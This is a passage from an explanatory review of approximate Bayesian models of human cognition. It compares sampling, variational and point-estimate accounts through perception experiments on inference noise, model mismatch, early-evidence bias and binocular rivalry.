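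The proposal leads to a new prediction. If people switch from exact calculation to sampling when a problem becomes too complex, their answers should suddenly become more variable at that point. An experimenter could test this by adding sub-goals one at a time. If people always sample, or always use a simple rule, there is no reason to expect a sudden change.

Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian models of cognition show that we are epistemically rational?*, goes further than Davis and argues that it is a mistake to see the mind as approximating Bayesian rationality, on any reasonable understanding of approximation. Levy allows that treating the brain as rational within its limits, as Lieder and Griffiths do, may still be a good research method.

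### Which versions survive

The claim that people are approximately Bayesian can't be tested on its own, because it leaves open what they assume, what they want and how they approximate. It can guide research, but a successful model doesn't confirm it the way a successful prediction confirms a theory. The claim that the brain can approximate the posterior of any generative model is almost certainly false, since this would require an efficient way to solve NP-hard problems. Limited resources also don't imply that people must approximate the ideal, as the shopping example shows.

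The complexity results don't affect weaker claims about goals. A theorist can use Bayes' rule to describe the problem that people face without saying that anything in their heads approximates it. Griffiths and colleagues say most Bayesian models do this.

A claim about approximation can also hold up if it is limited to one kind of problem. It must specify a generative model simple enough for the proposed algorithm to handle, fix the prior and loss by measuring them or fitting them to a different task, and predict errors that a rule needing less computation wouldn't make. The baking-time predictions meet some of these conditions, because the prior came from real cakes and there is only one unknown. But exact inference is easy with one unknown, and people who just remembered one or two cakes would give answers as varied as those observed.

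Harder problems would provide better tests. To explain how people find edges in a cluttered image, a sampling theorist would have to say how many steps the chain takes before people respond, and a variational theorist would have to say which connections between edges the brain ignores. Each theory would then predict which contours people miss, and experiments could show that prediction to be wrong.

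## Where human errors come from

Approximation is only one source of human error. Someone who misjudges which urn a row of marbles came from may have misread a colour in poor light, held a false belief about what the urns contain, or combined the evidence from the colours badly. These mistakes have different implications for Bayesian theories. The first is *sensory noise*, which leaves the inference intact, so an ideal observer with the same eyes would make the same errors. The second is *model mismatch*, or sound inference from wrong assumptions. Only the third is a departure from Bayes' rule. Errors in combining evidence can be random, which is *inference noise*, or the same every time, which is a bias.

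With the urns described earlier, each green marble should double the odds on urn A. Someone who wrongly thinks that urn B is half green will multiply the odds by 1.6 each time. Someone with inference noise might multiply them by 1.7 for one marble and 2.4 for the next. A fourth possibility is *response noise*, a random slip in choosing or giving the answer after the evidence is in. Each source leaves a different trace:

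| Source of error | Same evidence shown twice | Longer sequences | Perfectly clear evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory noise | Answers can differ | Random error grows with each item | Error disappears |
| Model mismatch or bias | Same answer | Same mistake with each item | Error remains |
| Inference noise | Answers can differ | Random error grows with each item | Error remains |
| Response noise | Answers can differ | Random error stays the same size | Error remains |

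If each marble adds inference noise with a variance of 0.25 to the log odds, the total variance from inference noise is 0.5 after two marbles and 4 after sixteen. If response noise has a variance of 1, its variance is still 1 after sixteen marbles.

Repeating the same sequences can show whether a person's errors are random or fixed. Suppose a person departs from the ideal observer's answer on 20 per cent of sequences. If the cause is a fixed mistake, they will give the same answer each time a sequence is repeated. If they instead have a 20 per cent chance of error every time they see any sequence, their answers to a sequence and its repeat will match only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time.

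Model mismatch and bias share a row because they can look identical. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to remove participants' reasons for holding a wrong model.

### Putting the prior on the screen

People are bad at using priors with two peaks, but it was unclear whether they failed to learn such priors or failed to calculate with them. To find out which, Acerbi and colleagues ran an experiment in 2014 that displayed the prior on every trial, so participants didn't have to learn or remember it.

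Twenty-four people saw a line of 100 dots representing children in a courtyard. One child, chosen at random, had thrown a ball straight ahead, and a yellow dot marked where it landed. Longer throws were less accurate. People had to place a cursor over the child who threw the ball. The density of the line of dots was the prior and the yellow dot was the evidence, and both stayed in view until the person responded. Everyone trained with bell-shaped priors of different widths. One group then continued with these, another saw single-peaked priors of other shapes, and a third saw mostly two-peaked ones.

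People used both the crowd and the ball, but they rarely did better than they could have by using only one. They came about as close to the best possible performance with two-peaked priors as with bell-shaped ones, so the trouble people had with two-peaked priors in earlier experiments probably came from learning them.

Acerbi and colleagues compared 24 observer models to find the remaining causes of error. Each model used one of three decision rules and could include sensory noise about the ball, noise in reading the prior, and occasional lapses of attention, in any combination. The best model included lapses, a noisy reading of the prior, and random variation in the posterior. It also included wrong beliefs about how accurate the throws were, which is model mismatch. Including noise in seeing the ball did not improve the model.

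In the winning model, people choose each location with a probability proportional to its posterior probability raised to some power. A power of 1 is probability matching. If two locations have posteriors of 0.7 and 0.3, a power of 2 means choosing the better one 84 per cent of the time, and a very high power means almost always choosing it. Most people's choices implied a power well above 1, so the comparison rejected probability matching. It also rejected a rule of averaging several draws, which often gives an answer between the peaks when the posterior has two.

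The experiment could not show whether the random variation arose in the calculation or in the choice, because every trial had one ball and one crowd. Separating the two requires trials with different amounts of evidence.

### Counting the cards

Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, varied the amount of evidence by showing participants between 2 and 16 "cards" at about three a second. Each card was a clear, high-contrast striped pattern, tilted at some angle. All the cards on a trial came from the same deck, and participants had to say which. In the version with two decks, one had an average tilt of 45° clockwise and the other 45° anticlockwise, but tilts varied so widely that any card could have come from either. A card tilted 45° multiplies the odds of the deck that tilts the same way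 by about 2.7, and one tilted 15° by about 1.6, while a vertical or horizontal card leaves the odds unchanged.

The 22 people in the first experiment did better with more cards but stayed well below the ideal observer. Their excess variability grew almost in proportion to the number of cards, which rules out response noise as the main cause. People can normally distinguish patterns of this kind when their tilts differ by two or three degrees. Sensory noise could explain the growth only if that threshold were 19°, or 23° in the version with three decks, although the patterns were of the same kind. A model with errors in the inference fitted better than either alternative by a factor of more than 10¹².

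In a second experiment, 17 new people sometimes heard a tone with the last card, which meant that they should classify that card alone. On these trials their threshold was 2.4°. An error of that size changes the odds by at most 9 per cent, far too little to explain the mistakes they made with whole sequences. When Drugowitsch and colleagues fitted all three sources at once, they attributed most of the excess variability to inference:

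| Source | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 6% | 1% |
| Inference | 89% | 96% |
| Response | 5% | 3% |

In the first experiment, errors in inference alone would have made people's choices differ from the ideal observer's 13 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for errors in vision and 3 per cent for errors in response.

"Inference" here includes both fixed biases and noise. As Sanborn and colleagues note, a deterministic calculation might also explain the inefficiency. The third experiment tested this by showing 18 people every sequence twice, many trials apart, without telling them. They repeated their choices more often than they would have if their errors were purely random, but much less often than if they had followed a fixed rule. Fixed biases accounted for 33 per cent of the shortfall with two decks and 37 per cent with three, and random noise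 accounted for the rest.

People gave too much weight to recent cards and to cards near vertical or horizontal. Their answers also became less consistent when the experimenters repeated a sequence in a different order, which makes no difference to an ideal observer. The method doesn't depend on identifying biases like these, because any mistake that stays the same from one showing to the next counts as a fixed error.

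People agreed with themselves no less often when the two showings were far apart. They should have agreed less often if the apparent noise were really a bias that drifted during the session. Inattention is also an unlikely explanation, since the fitted models allowed for lapses and accuracy was stable from the first half to the second.

With two decks, the random part alone destroyed 29 per cent of the information in each card, so a person would need about 14 cards to learn what an ideal observer learns from ten. The same researchers, Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart, found a similar gap in *Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating*. People were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for optimal inference with the same visual errors.

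### Searching without a time limit

Researchers can also isolate errors in inference by making the evidence so clear that the senses add little error. Stengård and van den Berg (2019), in *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*, did this with visual search, a task in which earlier studies had found people close to optimal. Thirty people looked at four ellipses and reported whether one of them was a target. Targets tilted clockwise on average and the other ellipses anticlockwise. In most conditions the two ranges of tilt overlapped, so even someone with perfect eyesight would sometimes be wrong. The display lasted either 67 milliseconds or until the person answered.

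An optimal observer works out, for each ellipse, how many times more probable its apparent tilt would be for a target than for a non-target, then averages the four ratios and reports a target if the average is above 1. In the brief displays, some ellipses were long and thin, which made their tilt easy to see, and others were rounder. With one participant's settings, an apparent tilt of 5° clockwise gives a ratio of about 25 for a thin ellipse and 3.3 for a rounder one. Suppose the other three ellipses are thin and seem to tilt 5° the other way, which gives each a ratio of 0.04. The average is then 6.3 if the clockwise ellipse is thin and 0.86 if it is rounder, so the optimal answer changes from "target" to "no target" even though the apparent tilts are the same.

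Across all conditions, people's sensitivity was 18.1 per cent below that of an ideal observer with the same sensory noise and rate of lapses. For example, if the ideal observer detected 80 per cent of targets and raised false alarms on 20 per cent of the other trials, a person with this shortfall would detect about 75 per cent and raise false alarms on about 25 per cent. The shortfall was 19.2 per cent with brief displays and 16.6 per cent with unlimited viewing. Allowing for the small amount of sensory noise that remained with unlimited viewing reduced the second figure to 12.1 per cent.

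Sensory noise can't fully explain human errors. Stengård and van den Berg compared people with an ideal observer who had no sensory noise. Flaws in the computation accounted for about 93 per cent of the lost performance when people could look for as long as they liked, but only 27 per cent when the display was brief. Inference errors account for a larger share of the loss when the display is easy to see, which helps to reconcile this result with that of Drugowitsch and colleagues, whose cards were also easy to see.

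The size of the shortfall also depends on how researchers fit their models. Stengård and van den Berg measured each person's sensory noise in a separate task and used those measurements to restrict the Bayesian models. When they removed the restrictions, the shortfall dropped to 11.7 per cent, mainly because the estimated share of trials with lapses of attention rose from 3.7 to 13.7 per cent. Earlier studies that reported near-optimal search may have missed errors in inference for the same reason.

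Of 14 models, an "imperfect Bayesian" fitted responses to brief displays best. In this model, the observer follows the optimal rule, but a random and possibly biased error is added to the result. With unlimited viewing, a much simpler rule fitted just as well, in which the observer reports a target if the most clockwise ellipse passes some threshold, again with random error. Every ellipse in those displays was equally easy to see, so the two rules nearly always agreed.

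Imperfect inference can come from wrong assumptions as well as from noise. Stengård and van den Berg simulated observers with four different flaws: random error in the evidence from each ellipse, an overestimate of how much tilts vary, an overestimate of their own sensory noise, and estimates of that noise that fluctuated. All four distorted the final result in much the same way, even though the two observers with overestimates calculated without any noise and were only wrong about the task or about themselves.

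### When a wrong model looks like noise

Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012), in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, had already argued that researchers blame noise for variability that comes from a poor model. In their example, a politician gets weekly approval ratings from two pollsters, one of whom asks 900 people and the other 100. The best estimate gives the larger poll nine times the weight, but a politician who doesn't know the sample sizes might take a plain average. If true approval is steady at 60 per cent, the best estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points from week to week, and the plain average about 2.6. Equal weights let through more of the polls' sampling error, so the politician's estimates look noisier even though averaging adds no randomness.

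The effect can be much larger in vision. Beck and colleagues simulated two detectors that classified a striped patch, with a little noise in each pixel, as tilted left or right. One was matched to the stripes and the other to stripes half as wide. For the same tilt, the mismatched detector's responses had a standard deviation 54 times that of the matched detector's. The mismatch amplified the pixel noise, which was the only source of variation in either detector's responses.

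In another simulation, a network of neurons combined sight and sound to locate an object. In a large network, random firing in individual neurons averaged out and hardly mattered. Giving too much weight to the less reliable sense caused errors that adding neurons could not remove. Beck and colleagues conclude that in complex tasks, where the brain can't have an exact model, poor approximations cause most of the variability in behaviour. A rough model can also cause errors even without internal noise. A program that recognises handwritten digits by comparing them with slightly altered examples may mistake a steeply rotated 2 for a 3, and it will repeat the mistake whenever it is given that image.

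The card experiments can rule out the simplest alternative to true inference noise, which is model mismatch alone. A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same cards, however bad the rule is, so it can't by itself explain why people contradicted themselves. Model mismatch needs fluctuations to amplify, and fluctuations in vision are a poor candidate because people could judge a single card to within 2.4°. For an error that small to distort choices as much as one of 19°, people's rule for turning tilt into evidence would have to be about eight times as steep as the correct one at almost every tilt. The rule that Drugowitsch and colleagues estimated from people's choices exaggerated some tilts but broadly followed the correct one.

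Fluctuations that arise after vision are harder to exclude. The brain has to hold a running total for several seconds, and a poorly matched way of storing or updating it could magnify small disturbances. An observer could not tell this apart from inference noise. But Beck and colleagues themselves argue that independent noise in single neurons averages out, so the disturbances would have to affect many neurons together.

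Their theory also implies that errors from poor models should matter more as tasks get harder. In the card task, fixed biases accounted for about the same share of the shortfall with three decks as with two. But even the three-deck task is much simpler than recognising a car, so the experiment gives little evidence about what limits people in harder tasks like that one.

A better test would change how well the stimulus suits the brain while keeping the information in it constant. Beck and colleagues suggest comparing moving dots with moving stripes, on the assumption that the visual system's motion filters are better suited to stripes. People's judgements should be equally variable for both if the variability comes from noise, but more variable for dots if it comes from a mismatched model.

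### Overlooking one's own noise

People can also make errors because they have a poor model of themselves, even when their model of the task is good. Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues argue in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* (2019) that people allow for noise in what they see but ignore the noise that their own reasoning adds.

Participants saw eight striped patches for 150 milliseconds and judged whether the average tilt was clockwise or anticlockwise from horizontal. The experimenters made the task harder by lowering the contrast, which made each patch harder to see, or by varying the tilts from patch to patch, which made the average harder to work out. They chose the levels so that each change lowered accuracy by about the same amount, roughly 12 per cent.

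On some trials, people first saw a letter indicating which answer had a 75 per cent chance of being right. An ideal observer should rely on this hint more when their own judgement is less accurate, whatever the reason. Suppose the patches seem to favour clockwise by 4 to 1 and the hint favours anticlockwise by 3 to 1. Someone who trusts their averaging will answer "clockwise", but someone who knows it is error-prone might treat the patches as evidence of only 2 to 1, and should then answer "anticlockwise".

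The 40 participants in the first two experiments relied on the hint more when contrast was low, as they should. When the tilts varied, they relied on it less than in the easy condition and were overconfident. In a third experiment, participants could decline to answer and be marked correct three times in four. They did so less often when the tilts varied than when contrast was low, although they were equally accurate in both conditions.

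Herce Castañón and colleagues compared three Bayesian models with identical amounts of noise. The first allowed for all of the noise, the second had no information about how varied the tilts were on a given trial, and the third allowed for noise in seeing but not in averaging. The third fitted best. It also explains why people still ignored the hint after correctly reporting that the tilts varied a lot. They kept ignoring it even when they got feedback after every trial or when the level of variability stayed constant for a whole block.

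People were as accurate with eight patches as with four, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that they looked at only some of the patches. Skipping patches would lower accuracy more when the tilts differed, but it should also have made people more accurate with four patches than with eight. A separate model estimated that 42 of 60 people used all eight.

The finding combines two kinds of error: noise in the averaging, and a mental model that leaves that noise out. The omission wouldn't by itself make people's answers more random, but it would make them overconfident and lead them to neglect base rates. Psychologists have often reported both errors in reasoning problems. It's unclear whether the omission explains them there, because judging a tilted patch is very different from reasoning about a written description of someone's job.

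### What the four accounts have to explain

Random errors in inference fit the sampling account best, and Drugowitsch and colleagues mention sampling as a possible cause. But to match their results, a sampler would have to make its draws as the cards arrive, as a particle filter does. Someone who weighs all the cards exactly and then reports one draw from the posterior adds the same amount of noise after 16 cards as after two, so that strategy is a special case of response noise, which fitted far worse. Stengård and van den Berg likewise found that a model in which the observer takes a few draws at the end explained visual search better than a flawless Bayesian model did, but clearly worse than their imperfect Bayesian model. Acerbi and colleagues' results are still consistent with people building a rough posterior from a few draws and then choosing the best location in it.

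The variational account predicts stable biases, so it could explain about a third of the shortfall in the card task, though nobody has derived the weight people give to recent cards from a particular family of distributions. It doesn't readily explain the other two thirds, unless the approximation amplifies noise in the way Beck and colleagues describe. In *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), from Friston's group, argue that people who behave suboptimally may be making optimal inferences from unusual prior beliefs. Such beliefs could explain consistent mistakes, but if they are fixed, they can't explain why someone gives two different answers to the same cards.

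On the bounded account, imprecision may be worth tolerating if precision takes a lot of resources, as Prat-Carrabin and colleagues assume in one of their models. Drugowitsch and colleagues add that the bias towards recent cards might be sensible for a noisy mind, because the evidence from early cards has passed through more noisy steps. But this would mean that people allow for their own noise, and Herce Castañón and colleagues found that they fail to. That failure is awkward for the bounded account in general, since a mind that doesn't know how inaccurate its reasoning is will have trouble deciding how much more of it to do. Herce Castañón and colleagues suggest that accounting for every source of noise might slow decisions too much, but they haven't tested this.

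People fall short of the Bayesian ideal even when they can see perfectly well, which gives sceptics some support. But a simple rule followed exactly explains these errors no better than exact Bayesian inference does, because it too would always give the same answer to the same cards. Sceptics therefore also have to assume noise, and the presence of noise doesn't show which rule people are following. In visual search, the simple rule and the Bayesian one were indistinguishable until some ellipses were harder to see than others. People then gave more weight to the clearer ellipses, which the simple rule could not do.

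## Perception experiments that compare the accounts

Almost any account of approximation can explain why people fall short of the ideal observer. Fitting several accounts to the same responses compares them more directly. Schütt, Yoo and colleagues (2023) did this in *Point Estimate Observers*, using data from five published vision experiments. They added a new account, the *point estimate observer*, which judges each option by its single most probable explanation instead of summing over all explanations.

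### Adding up explanations or choosing the best one

Suppose the commuter has to decide which side of the station to search for the bicycle. The west side has one rack, with a posterior probability of 0.4, and the east side has three, with 0.2 each. A Bayesian adds up the probabilities on each side and goes east, where the chance of finding the bicycle is 60 per cent. A point estimate observer compares only the most probable rack on each side and goes west.

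In the experiments, each stimulus has a true value s, such as its tilt, but the observer gets only a noisy measurement x and has to say which category C the stimulus came from. The two observers score each category differently and choose the one with the higher score:

Bayesian: P(C) × ∫ p(x | s) p(s | C) ds

Point estimate: P(C) × max over s of [p(x | s) p(s | C)]

Finding a maximum usually takes less computation than integrating, because the observer can start from one guess about the stimulus and keep improving it. Schütt and colleagues concede that this may not be true of the brain, since nobody knows exactly what problem it solves or how.

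The maximum leaves out how many other values would explain the measurement almost as well, which biases the observer towards the category with the narrower range. In the earlier example with narrow and wide categories of tilts, raising the measurement error from 1° to 10° moves the Bayesian boundary from 5.4° to 12.6° and the point estimate boundary from 5.5° to 23.4°. The two observers are almost indistinguishable when the stimulus is clear, but the point estimate observer chooses the narrow category far too often when it is blurred. Someone could correct this bias by adjusting their criterion to the noise level, so Schütt and colleagues tested one version of the point estimate observer with a fixed criterion and another with the best criterion for each noise level.

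They also tested two samplers. The *importance sampling observer* draws possible stimuli at random from each category and averages how well they explain the measurement. The *joint sampling observer* runs a Metropolis chain over categories and stimuli together and counts how often each category comes up. The last model was a variational observer with a mean-field belief, which treats the category and the stimulus as independent.

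### Five tasks, no overall winner

Schütt and colleagues fitted each model to each participant separately, choosing the parameters that made the person's responses most probable. Every model allowed for sensory noise, a bias towards one answer, random noise in the choice and occasional lapses. The sampling models had one extra parameter, the number of draws, up to 1,000.

The table gives each model's average advantage over the Bayesian observer in log-likelihood points. With a one-point advantage, a person's responses are about 2.7 times as probable under the model as under the Bayesian observer, and with a five-point advantage they are about 150 times as probable.

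| Task | Point estimate, fixed criterion | Point estimate, best criterion | Importance sampling | Joint sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did this tilt come from the narrow or the wide category? | +25.1 | Same as Bayesian | +28.3 | +19.7 |
| Are two partly hidden line segments in line? | −3.0 | +5.8 | −2.8 | −20.3 |
| Is there a target among two to six patches? | Worse | Slightly worse | Worse | Worse |
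| Which way does the odd one out of four patches tilt? | −174 | −174 | +9.6 | −1.4 |
| Did one of four ellipses change its tilt? | −2.0 | About equal | −1.3 | −3.5 |

In the first task, the variational observer also fitted better than the Bayesian one, by 19.5 points. The result is therefore evidence against exact inference, but it does little to show which approximation is right. Importance sampling was 3.2 points ahead of the point estimate observer, and standard penalties for its extra parameter would cut that lead by 1 to 3.8 points. These figures are averages over 11 participants who differed widely, and the Bayesian observer fitted some of them better.

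The clearest result against point estimates comes from an odd-one-out task. People saw four striped patches for a twentieth of a second. Three of them, the distractors, had the same tilt, and people had to say whether the fourth, the target, tilted left or right, without knowing which patch it was. A Bayesian observer adds up all the possibilities for each answer, whereas a point estimate observer considers only the best candidate for each. Slightly tilted distractors should pull a Bayesian's answers towards their own tilt, because they are easy to confuse with the target. Strongly tilted distractors should have little effect, because a target that could be confused with them would tilt strongly enough for its direction to be clear. People's answers followed this pattern closely, and the Bayesian observer fitted all nine participants better than the point estimate observer.

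Schütt and colleagues offer several possible reasons why this task was different. The visual system may have a specialised way of detecting an odd item, or the participants, mostly graduate student friends of the experimenter, may have been unusually diligent. Using point estimates also reduces accuracy more in this task than in the others, so people may have switched to a better method because it was worth the effort. The last explanation would fit bounded accounts of inference, but nobody measured the effort.

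### What a thousand draws mean

With enough draws, a sampler gives the same answers as the Bayesian observer. If the best-fitting sampler uses nearly 1,000 draws and still fits worse than the Bayesian observer, the errors that come from taking fewer draws do not help explain what people do. This happened in the line-segment task, where the best fit used more than 900 draws for four of the eight participants with importance sampling and seven of the eight with joint sampling. The fitted numbers of draws were also very high in the search task.

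This can't be compared directly with Vul and colleagues' suggestion that people often rely on one or a few draws, because they meant draws from the posterior, whereas the importance sampler draws from each category before considering the measurement. If the measurement is 5° with an error of 1°, only about 12 per cent of draws from the wide category fall within 2° of it, so most of the others contribute almost nothing. A thousand of these draws may be equivalent to about a hundred from the posterior, which is still far more than Vul and colleagues suggested.

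The fits also gave every model a separate source of random choice, so a sampling model could improve on the Bayesian observer only by predicting the pattern of people's errors, not just that their answers would vary. This makes the test fair to the Bayesian observer, but it could hide sampling if the brain's sampling errors resemble ordinary choice noise.

Importance sampling did better than joint sampling in every task. Unlike the joint sampler, it draws its samples independently. But the joint sampler proposed each new hypothesis at random from the prior. The local samplers that theorists use to explain anchoring make a small change to the last hypothesis instead, so the comparison provides little evidence about them.

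### Why the variational observer dropped out

The variational observer could perform only the first task. In the others, some combinations of category and stimulus are impossible, and a mean-field belief can't represent that because it treats category and stimulus as independent. Suppose an observer has to say whether a bar tilts left or right, and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it tilts left. A mean-field belief would give a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 to the combination of a "right" category and a leftward tilt, which can't occur. The usual divergence, D(q ‖ posterior), is infinite for any belief that gives any probability to an impossible state, so the observer can keep it finite only by becoming certain of one answer.

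A similar problem arises in the line-segment task. Segments on the same line must have equal heights, while separate segments almost never do. The only belief that allows both answers is restricted to equal heights, so the observer would always report a single line with complete confidence.

Reversing the divergence removes the infinite penalty, but the best independent belief then has exactly the correct probability for each category. The observer therefore answers every question in these tasks as a Bayesian would, so Schütt and colleagues left this version out.

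A variational theorist can reply that people's generative models may treat "impossible" combinations as merely very improbable. This is reasonable, but the predictions then depend on how improbable people think those combinations are, which the theory doesn't specify. The theorist could also choose a family of distributions that keeps the link between category and stimulus. The results therefore count against one mean-field observer with the correct model of the task, not against variational inference in general.

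### A bias towards early evidence

Some approximations use different algorithms but make the same prediction. Suppose a person watches a noisy display for a second and has to say whether it contains a vertical or a horizontal pattern. An ideal observer would give every moment of the display equal weight, but in some experiments people and monkeys give more weight to what they saw first.

Haefner, Berkes and Fiser (2014), in *The implications of perception as probabilistic inference for correlated neural variability*, derived this bias from sampling. In their model, sensory neurons combine the image with the rest of the brain's current beliefs, and a decision area counts the resulting samples as evidence. If the decision area leans slightly towards "vertical", its feedback makes the next sensory samples look more vertical. The decision area then counts those samples as new evidence for "vertical",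 even though they partly reflect its own feedback. Each repetition strengthens the initial lean. The same feedback also affects correlations between neurons in the visual cortex.

An exact observer would avoid the loop by subtracting the influence of the prior before counting the evidence. If an approximate observer subtracts too little, so that its current belief grows by 10 per cent with each new frame of the display, the first of ten frames ends up with about 2.4 times (1.1⁹) the weight of the last.

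In Haefner and colleagues' model, the bias toward early evidence followed from sampling while the evidence was still arriving and was not built in. They also predicted that the bias would be weak when the evidence is clear. This fits an experiment in which rats counted loud clicks and gave equal weight to early and late ones. If the clicks had been barely audible, the rats should have given more weight to the early ones.

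Sampling turned out not to be essential. Lange, Chattoraj and colleagues (2021), in *A confirmation bias in perceptual decision-making due to hierarchical approximate inference*, a group that included Haefner, obtained the same bias with both a sampler and a mean-field observer. The sampler can't subtract the prior accurately with only a few draws, and its bias disappears when it takes many. The mean-field observer keeps no record of how its beliefs about the category and the image depend on each other, so it can't tell how much of what it "sees" came from its own expectations. (This observer doesn't run into infinite penalties because any sensory signal can occur under either category.)

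Lange and colleagues also explained why only some experiments find a bias towards early evidence. A task can be hard because each frame is difficult to see, as with a faint drift in a cloud of moving dots, or because each frame is weak evidence about the answer, as with a single loud click on one side. The feedback is strong in the dots task because someone who knows the answer can predict the next frame well, and weak in the clicks task because they can't.

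Lange and colleagues showed 12 people sequences of ten striped frames, each tilted 45° to the left or right, and asked which tilt was more common. In one condition, the frames were hard to see, but about nine in ten tilted the same way. In the other, they were easy to see, but the two tilts were almost equally common. All 12 people gave relatively more weight to early frames in the first condition than in the second, and the difference was statistically significant for nine of them individually.

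People might instead have stopped paying attention once they had made up their minds, which would also make early frames count for more. Lange and colleagues fitted a model that allowed for both explanations. Removing the self-reinforcing growth of beliefs eliminated 99 per cent of the early bias, while removing the stopping rule eliminated only 18 per cent. (The two effects interact, so the percentages don't add up to 100.)

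This is good evidence for feedback that the brain fails to subtract completely. It is weaker evidence for the whole model, because some people gave more weight to late frames in the second condition. Neither approximation predicts that on its own, so Lange and colleagues had to add gradual forgetting. The sampler and the mean-field observer both produce the early bias, so finding it can't show whether the sampling or the variational account is right.

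### Images that keep changing

When each eye receives a different image, people usually see the two images alternate every few seconds. *Multistability and Perceptual Inference* (Gershman, Vul and Tenenbaum, 2012) explains this *binocular rivalry* as a Markov chain moving between two probable interpretations. The model assumes that both eyes view the same scene but that something may block or damage part of one eye's view. It uses Gibbs sampling to infer, patch by patch, what the scene looks like and which eye to ignore.

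The model explains how long people see each image, as well as why perception switches. The lengths of these periods usually follow a gamma distribution, with few very short or very long ones. The model produces this distribution because many neighbouring patches have to change before the whole image does. If a single random event could cause a switch, very short periods would be the most common. The model also explains why a new image often spreads across the field of view like a wave, since a patch is more likely to change once its neighbours have. A gap in the image slows the wave in the model, as it does in experiments.

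Moreno-Bote, Knill and Pouget (2011), in *Bayesian sampling in visual perception*, tested a more specific prediction. They showed people two overlapping moving gratings, either of which could appear to be in front, and varied two cues to their depth. If people see each interpretation in proportion to its posterior probability, the odds from the two cues should multiply. Suppose people see the left-moving grating in front 70 per cent of the time with one cue alone, and 80 per cent with the other alone. With both cues, the odds should be 7/3 × 4, so people should see it in front about 90 per cent of the time. Averaging the percentages would give 75. They found that people followed the multiplication rule.

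The rule doesn't prove that people sample from the exact posterior, because the odds would also multiply if the brain first raised every probability to the same power. In *Circular inference in bistable perception*, Leptourgos, Notredame and colleagues (2020) gave 55 people visual cues and instructions that favoured one interpretation of the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip in depth. But the effects of cues and instructions interacted in a way incompatible with optimal Bayesian integration. A model of *circular inference*, in which the brain counts some information more than once, predicted the results well. Double counting also causes the early bias in Lange and colleagues' models.

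*A functional theory of bistable perception based on dynamical circular inference* objects that a system sampling this way, with one sample at a time and each closely related to the last, takes a very long time to estimate a probability. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that another part of the brain might collect the samples. Theories without sampling can also explain the switching in rivalry. In *A predictive coding account of bistable perception*, the current interpretation becomes a prior that favours itself, but evidence for the other interpretation remains and acts as a prediction error. Older neural models explain switching by groups of neurons that suppress each other and gradually tire. Gershman and colleagues don't dispute those models and think sampling may explain what such circuits achieve. Rivalry is therefore good evidence that perception can move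 between interpretations, but weaker evidence that it does so in order to sample.

### Switching instead of combining

Average estimates can make people look more Bayesian than they are. Laquitaine and Gardner (2018), in *A Switching Observer for Human Perceptual Estimation*, asked people to estimate the direction of moving dots when some directions were more common than others. Suppose the most common direction is rightward (0°), the dots move at 40°, and the prior and the evidence are equally reliable. A Bayesian's estimates would cluster around 20°. Someone who reports the most common direction half the time and the direction they saw the other half would also average 20°, but their estimates would cluster around 0° and 40°.

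Laquitaine and Gardner found that the averages and overall spread of people's estimates agreed well with a basic Bayesian model, but the estimates formed two clusters, one near the prior and one near the evidence. A *switching observer* model, which relies on either the prior or the evidence on each trial, fitted the estimates better than the basic model and several other Bayesian models.

The simplest sampling account has trouble explaining this result. Combining a bell-shaped prior with a bell-shaped likelihood gives a posterior with a single peak, at 20° in the example, and draws from it should cluster there. A variational observer with a Gaussian belief would find the same peak. A sampling account could explain the result if people suspect that the prior or the evidence is misleading on any given trial, because the posterior could then have two peaks and a single draw would look like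 switching. But this changes the generative model to fit the result. The switching observer model needs no such change, and it supports the sceptics' view that simple rules can produce nearly Bayesian averages.

### Keeping up with a changing world

The sampling account does better in a task where people have to keep revising their beliefs. In a second 2021 paper, in Psychological Review, Prat-Carrabin, Robert Wilson and other colleagues studied how people tracked a hidden quantity that occasionally jumped to a new value. In one condition a jump was equally likely at any time, while in the other the jumps came at fairly regular intervals. If jumps come about every ten observations, a surprising observation soon after a jump is probably noise, but the same observation ten observations after the jump probably means the quantity has jumped again.

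People adjusted to these patterns as a Bayesian would, though not optimally. The variability of their answers also changed with the timing of the jumps, which is hard to explain with response noise of a fixed size. The best-fitting models kept a modest set of random samples, as a particle filter does. This is consistent with the card experiments, where most of the noise arose while people combined the evidence. A deterministic variational account would need an extra source of noise that also changed with the timing of the jumps to produce this variability.

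Variational models can also be tested in tasks of this kind. *Comparative Analysis of Behavioral Models for Adaptive Learning in Changing Environments* compares the hierarchical Gaussian filter, which uses a variational approximation, with another established model and concludes that behavioural data can distinguish between them. Comparing that filter directly with a particle filter would be more informative if both had the same generative model. Otherwise, a difference in fit might reflect what people assume about the world instead of how they calculate.

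### Designs that would separate the accounts

In Schütt and colleagues' simulations, samplers limited to ten draws lost the most accuracy when the stimuli were clear, while the point estimate observer with the best criterion lost accuracy mainly when the stimuli were very noisy. An experimenter could therefore compare the accounts by measuring how far people fall short of the ideal at many levels of noise. Random response errors would also lower accuracy for clear stimuli, so the experimenter would have to measure those errors separately. Schütt and colleagues particularly recommend changing how uncertain people are about the stimulus without changing the probability of each category. A Bayesian's choices should then stay the same, while a point estimate observer's could change.

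Schütt and colleagues suggest testing whether people treat unknowns as independent by asking about two linked features at once. Suppose a brief display of two patches leaves a 40 per cent chance that both tilt left, a 40 per cent chance that both tilt right, and a 10 per cent chance of each mixed combination. After the display has gone, the experimenter reveals that the first patch tilted left and asks about the second. A Bayesian should be 80 per cent sure that the second tilted left too. A mean-field observer who had kept only a separate belief about each patch would still put the chance at 50 per cent. Someone who remembered several samples of the whole display could use the ones in which the first patch tilted left, and on average would come close to the Bayesian answer.

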